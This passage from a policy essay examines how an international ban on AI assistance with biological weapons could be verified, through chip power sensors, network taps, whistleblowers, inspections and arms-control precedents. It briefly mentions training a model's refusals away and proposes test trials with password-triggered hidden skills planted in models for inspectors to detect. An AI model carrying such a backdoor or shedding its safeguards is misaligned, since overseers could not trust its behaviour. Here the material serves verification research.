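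| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Yes, if inspectors can decrypt and interpret the data |
| Sensors outside chips | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Unsolved technical problems | No, mainly the amount of computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Could start soon | Yes, if staff know about it |
| Interviews | What staff reveal when questioned | Could start soon | Yes, if staff know and can't hide it |
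| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | Already in use | Yes, but other countries have to trust the agency |

In a check on computing that uses the sensors, the developer would first declare what its chips did. Inspectors would rerun random pieces of that work on computers they trust and see whether they get roughly the same results. They would then compare the power the chips used with the power the declared work should have needed. A large gap would suggest that the chips were also doing something else.

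Researchers are still developing these methods. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes an attempt to check declarations about AI workloads by measuring the electric current that chips draw. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device, so far only an outline design, that would record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The operator could later use this record to show that the traffic matched its declarations.

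Power use alone can't reveal that someone has asked an AI for help with a weapon. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it can't even distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or financial modelling.

The plan also covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips over several months. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when used on a small scale. Security features and network taps might help with small-scale use, for instance by keeping a model encrypted so that it runs only on approved chips. The sensors would not help, because a small violation would fall within their margin of error.

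The biological record best supports the layers that rely on people, since defectors exposed the Soviet programme. Many people know something about a frontier model. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. Scher suggests copying the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a government that wanted to use an existing model for weapons work might need only a small, carefully chosen team, and AI systems may do more of the work in future.

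### Other proposals, and the rule they would check

Scher and Thiergart surveyed ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether test results come from the right model. Only the last has much to do with weapons assistance. Most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research, but they argue that giving inspectors access can often substitute for the missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

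They also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. A model that refused to help with biological weapons even when a government asked would be valuable, but the government might own a copy of the weights and train the refusals away.

Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for a related problem, checking a ban on some kinds of AI research. One is to monitor what people ask AI systems and what answers they get. A similar system could look for weapons assistance directly, which chip sensors can't do, but it would require an enormous amount of surveillance. The paper's evidence on small projects is also discouraging. About half of the technical innovations behind two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took no more computing capacity to develop than about eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that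 small.

All of these plans assume that governments have already written a rule worth checking. One possible rule would require companies to test each frontier model for weapons assistance and fix any serious problem before releasing it widely. Inspectors could check that, but a model might pass the test and still help an attacker. A rule that nobody may get material help with weapons from AI would match the purpose of the ban exactly, but no inspector could check it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes the same trade-off between accuracy and verifiability in the conditions for ending a limit on AI development.

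Arms control has dealt with this problem before by choosing measurable substitutes. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement to limit missile exports, uses range and payload. AI does not yet have an equally good substitute for dangerousness. The amount of computing used in training is easy to define, but as chips and methods improve, a fixed limit will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models.

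### The American objections of 2001, applied to AI

The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, would expose American biodefence and would endanger companies' secrets.

The argument about cheats is weaker for a rule on new frontier models. Mahley had complained that inspectors would mostly visit countries that were unlikely to be cheating. AI inspectors would spend much of their time in the United States, but they would be needed there because most of the leading models come from there. The argument is stronger than it was in 2001 for a rule on how people use models. A person with a downloaded model needs no laboratory until the physical work on a weapon begins. The BWC applies to that work, but it has no inspectors.

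The argument that inspections would expose defence secrets is stronger for an AI ban than for the Biological Weapons Convention, under almost any rule. A government's tests for weapons assistance show which routes to a weapon its experts think would work and which models would help. An inspector looking for biological weapons work might also see some of the many lawful uses of AI that armed forces want to keep secret. Governments could avoid most of this exposure by limiting inspections to commercial models, but that would leave out their own weapons programmes, the most obvious thing for a ban between states to cover.

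AI companies also have more to lose from inspections, since a visitor who copied a frontier model's weights would have the product itself. But AI secrets may eventually be easier to protect, because inspectors could test a model without seeing its weights, whereas inspectors who walk through a factory will remember what they saw. The trade secrets argument is stronger for AI today, but it could become the weakest of the three if the confidential computing that would allow such tests withstands serious attempts to break it.

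In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) expect governments to accept more openness about AI if they think the risks are greater. The American position in 2001 fits this fairly well. The administration thought the protocol would reduce the risk very little, so even a small threat to secrets seemed unacceptable.

### Whether nuclear or chemical treaties are a better model

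Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, prefer to draw lessons from nuclear arms control rather than biology, because the stakes are comparable and rival superpowers have a long record of checking each other's nuclear weapons. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also draws on nuclear arms control and presents the nuclear taboo as an example of how governments can make a dangerous technology morally unacceptable.

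The nuclear model suits chips well. Like nuclear material, advanced chips are scarce, countable and hard to make. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and another, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors once had to distinguish two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. This approach suits AI weapons assistance less well because, as Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge, AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome in advance. Biological inspectors have no measurement that reveals purpose either, which is the main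 reason the BWC remains a good comparison.

Chemical inspections offer lessons about dealing with private companies, though they also depend on measuring substances. Wasil and colleagues compared the BWC with nuclear, chemical and export control agreements and concluded that strong inspection powers had been vital to the nuclear and chemical organisations. That is probably true, but those organisations also had an easier job, and they still needed outside information. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and the IAEA's inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Defectors gave similar help to inspectors in Russia and Iraq.

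A scheme for AI could use nuclear verification methods to track chips and draw on experience with the Biological Weapons Convention to decide what to ask about the people who use those chips.

### Starting with voluntary reports

Supporters of a voluntary start can point out that binding checks are not ready, so governments that wait for secure chips and agreed tests may spend years with no arrangement. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, but note that Cold War governments also used confidence-building measures to reduce risk.

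Voluntary arrangements sometimes work. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that many successful agreements were not legally binding, and that states have sometimes shown restraint without a formal agreement. A practice that states follow for long enough can become customary international law. CNAS (2022), an American think tank, argues that small steps now could help prepare for later agreements.

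As a practical step, the United States and China might each run the same harmless questions on the same downloadable model and compare results. They could learn whether their testers agree without revealing any secrets. The protocol's negotiators never had enough shared experience of this kind. Researchers from the two countries already work together on the subject. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate.

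Reports might also correct dangerous mistakes about a rival's weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published on the day of the September 2026 summit, argues that perceptions of AI-made biological weapons may drive the risk more than actual capabilities do. If a government started a weapons programme because it wrongly believed its rival had one, even an unverified exchange of reports could help, provided the government believed its rival's report. The BWC's experience gives little reason to expect that it would.

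### Insisting on binding checks from the outset

The opposite view is that a weak arrangement will stay weak. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They warn that military AI could follow the "BWC path", in which governments sign treaties with voluntary reporting and no verification.

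The CBMs support this warning, since the forms and the dispute over whether filing is compulsory have changed little in decades. Officials got used to the system, and governments that disliked inspections could cite the reports as evidence that they were doing something. An AI scheme could turn out the same way, especially if companies came to depend on a form that required very little of them.

Another reason to start soon is that frontier AI may not stay so concentrated. A binding system that starts now could have far fewer places to monitor than one that starts in ten years. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can already constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis,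 arguing that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

The history is less clear than this suggests. BWC members spent six years negotiating a binding protocol even though the CBMs were in place, and the protocol failed for other reasons. The count of 128 agreements also doesn't follow each one over time, so it can't show how often a weak agreement later became a strong one. Strong verification doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last, either. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor.

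Wan and colleagues recommend the method that produced the ban on cluster munitions. Willing governments set a deadline, allowed votes and did not wait for every country to join. That treaty received 111 signatures without the United States, Russia or China. An AI treaty made this way could still damage the reputation of countries that stayed out, but without the United States and China it would cover almost none of the companies that train frontier models.

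### Relying on national action

James Lewis, in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls demands for a separate AI agreement premature. Lewis argues that the major powers disagree about the danger, that China might use negotiations to slow the United States down, and that nobody understands AI well enough to set lasting thresholds. AI may make it easier to design a weapon, but it doesn't make the weapon easier to use or remove the attacker's reasons not to use it. Lewis would rather amend existing agreements, which already ban biological weapons.

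Amending the BWC would be slow because of how its members make decisions. Someone who shares these doubts could go further and rely on national measures, such as testing models before release, prosecuting people who seek help with weapons, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A government can do all of this without trusting a rival. It can also search a house, question a suspect and demand a company's records, and international inspectors are unlikely to get those powers. Since the worry is often about private attackers, the police may be better placed than inspectors to stop them.

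This case is strong for private attackers but much weaker for governments. The Soviet government ran Biopreparat itself, so its police were not going to close it. National rules also apply only within a country's borders, while downloadable models and epidemics can cross them. If one country lets its companies publish models that help with weapons, careful laws elsewhere will give only partial protection.

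Lewis wrote shortly before the United States and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue. That agreement slightly weakens the claim that serious discussion is impossible, though the two governments have not said they will discuss weapons assistance.

### What evidence would decide between them

Governments would learn most about whether binding checks can work from trials in which the host hides something for inspectors to find. A host could prepare 20 models and give five of them a harmless skill that stands in for forbidden weapons knowledge and appears only after a password. Foreign inspectors would then try to identify the five. The case for binding checks would be much stronger if they usually succeeded, with few false alarms and no leaks. If they usually failed even with good access, governments would have reason to put more effort into national measures.

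Governments also need to know how much computing power a model needs to give dangerous help. Researchers could give people with similar training a harmless laboratory task and compare how well they do with a frontier model, with a small downloadable model and with neither. If only the frontier model made much difference, inspecting a few companies could cover most of the danger for a while. If the small model helped nearly as much, those inspections would miss most of the danger.

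The argument over voluntary measures is harder to test, because nobody can observe how the same agreement would have developed under different rules. But researchers could study past agreements that began with voluntary reporting and record how many later gained binding checks, how long that took and what prompted the change. Governments could also build a test into a new AI exchange by agreeing at the start to answer one another's questions about their reports and hold at least one joint trial within three years. Doing both would be some evidence that a voluntary scheme can grow. If they only kept filing reports, supporters of binding checks would have a much better argument than they can make from the BWC today.
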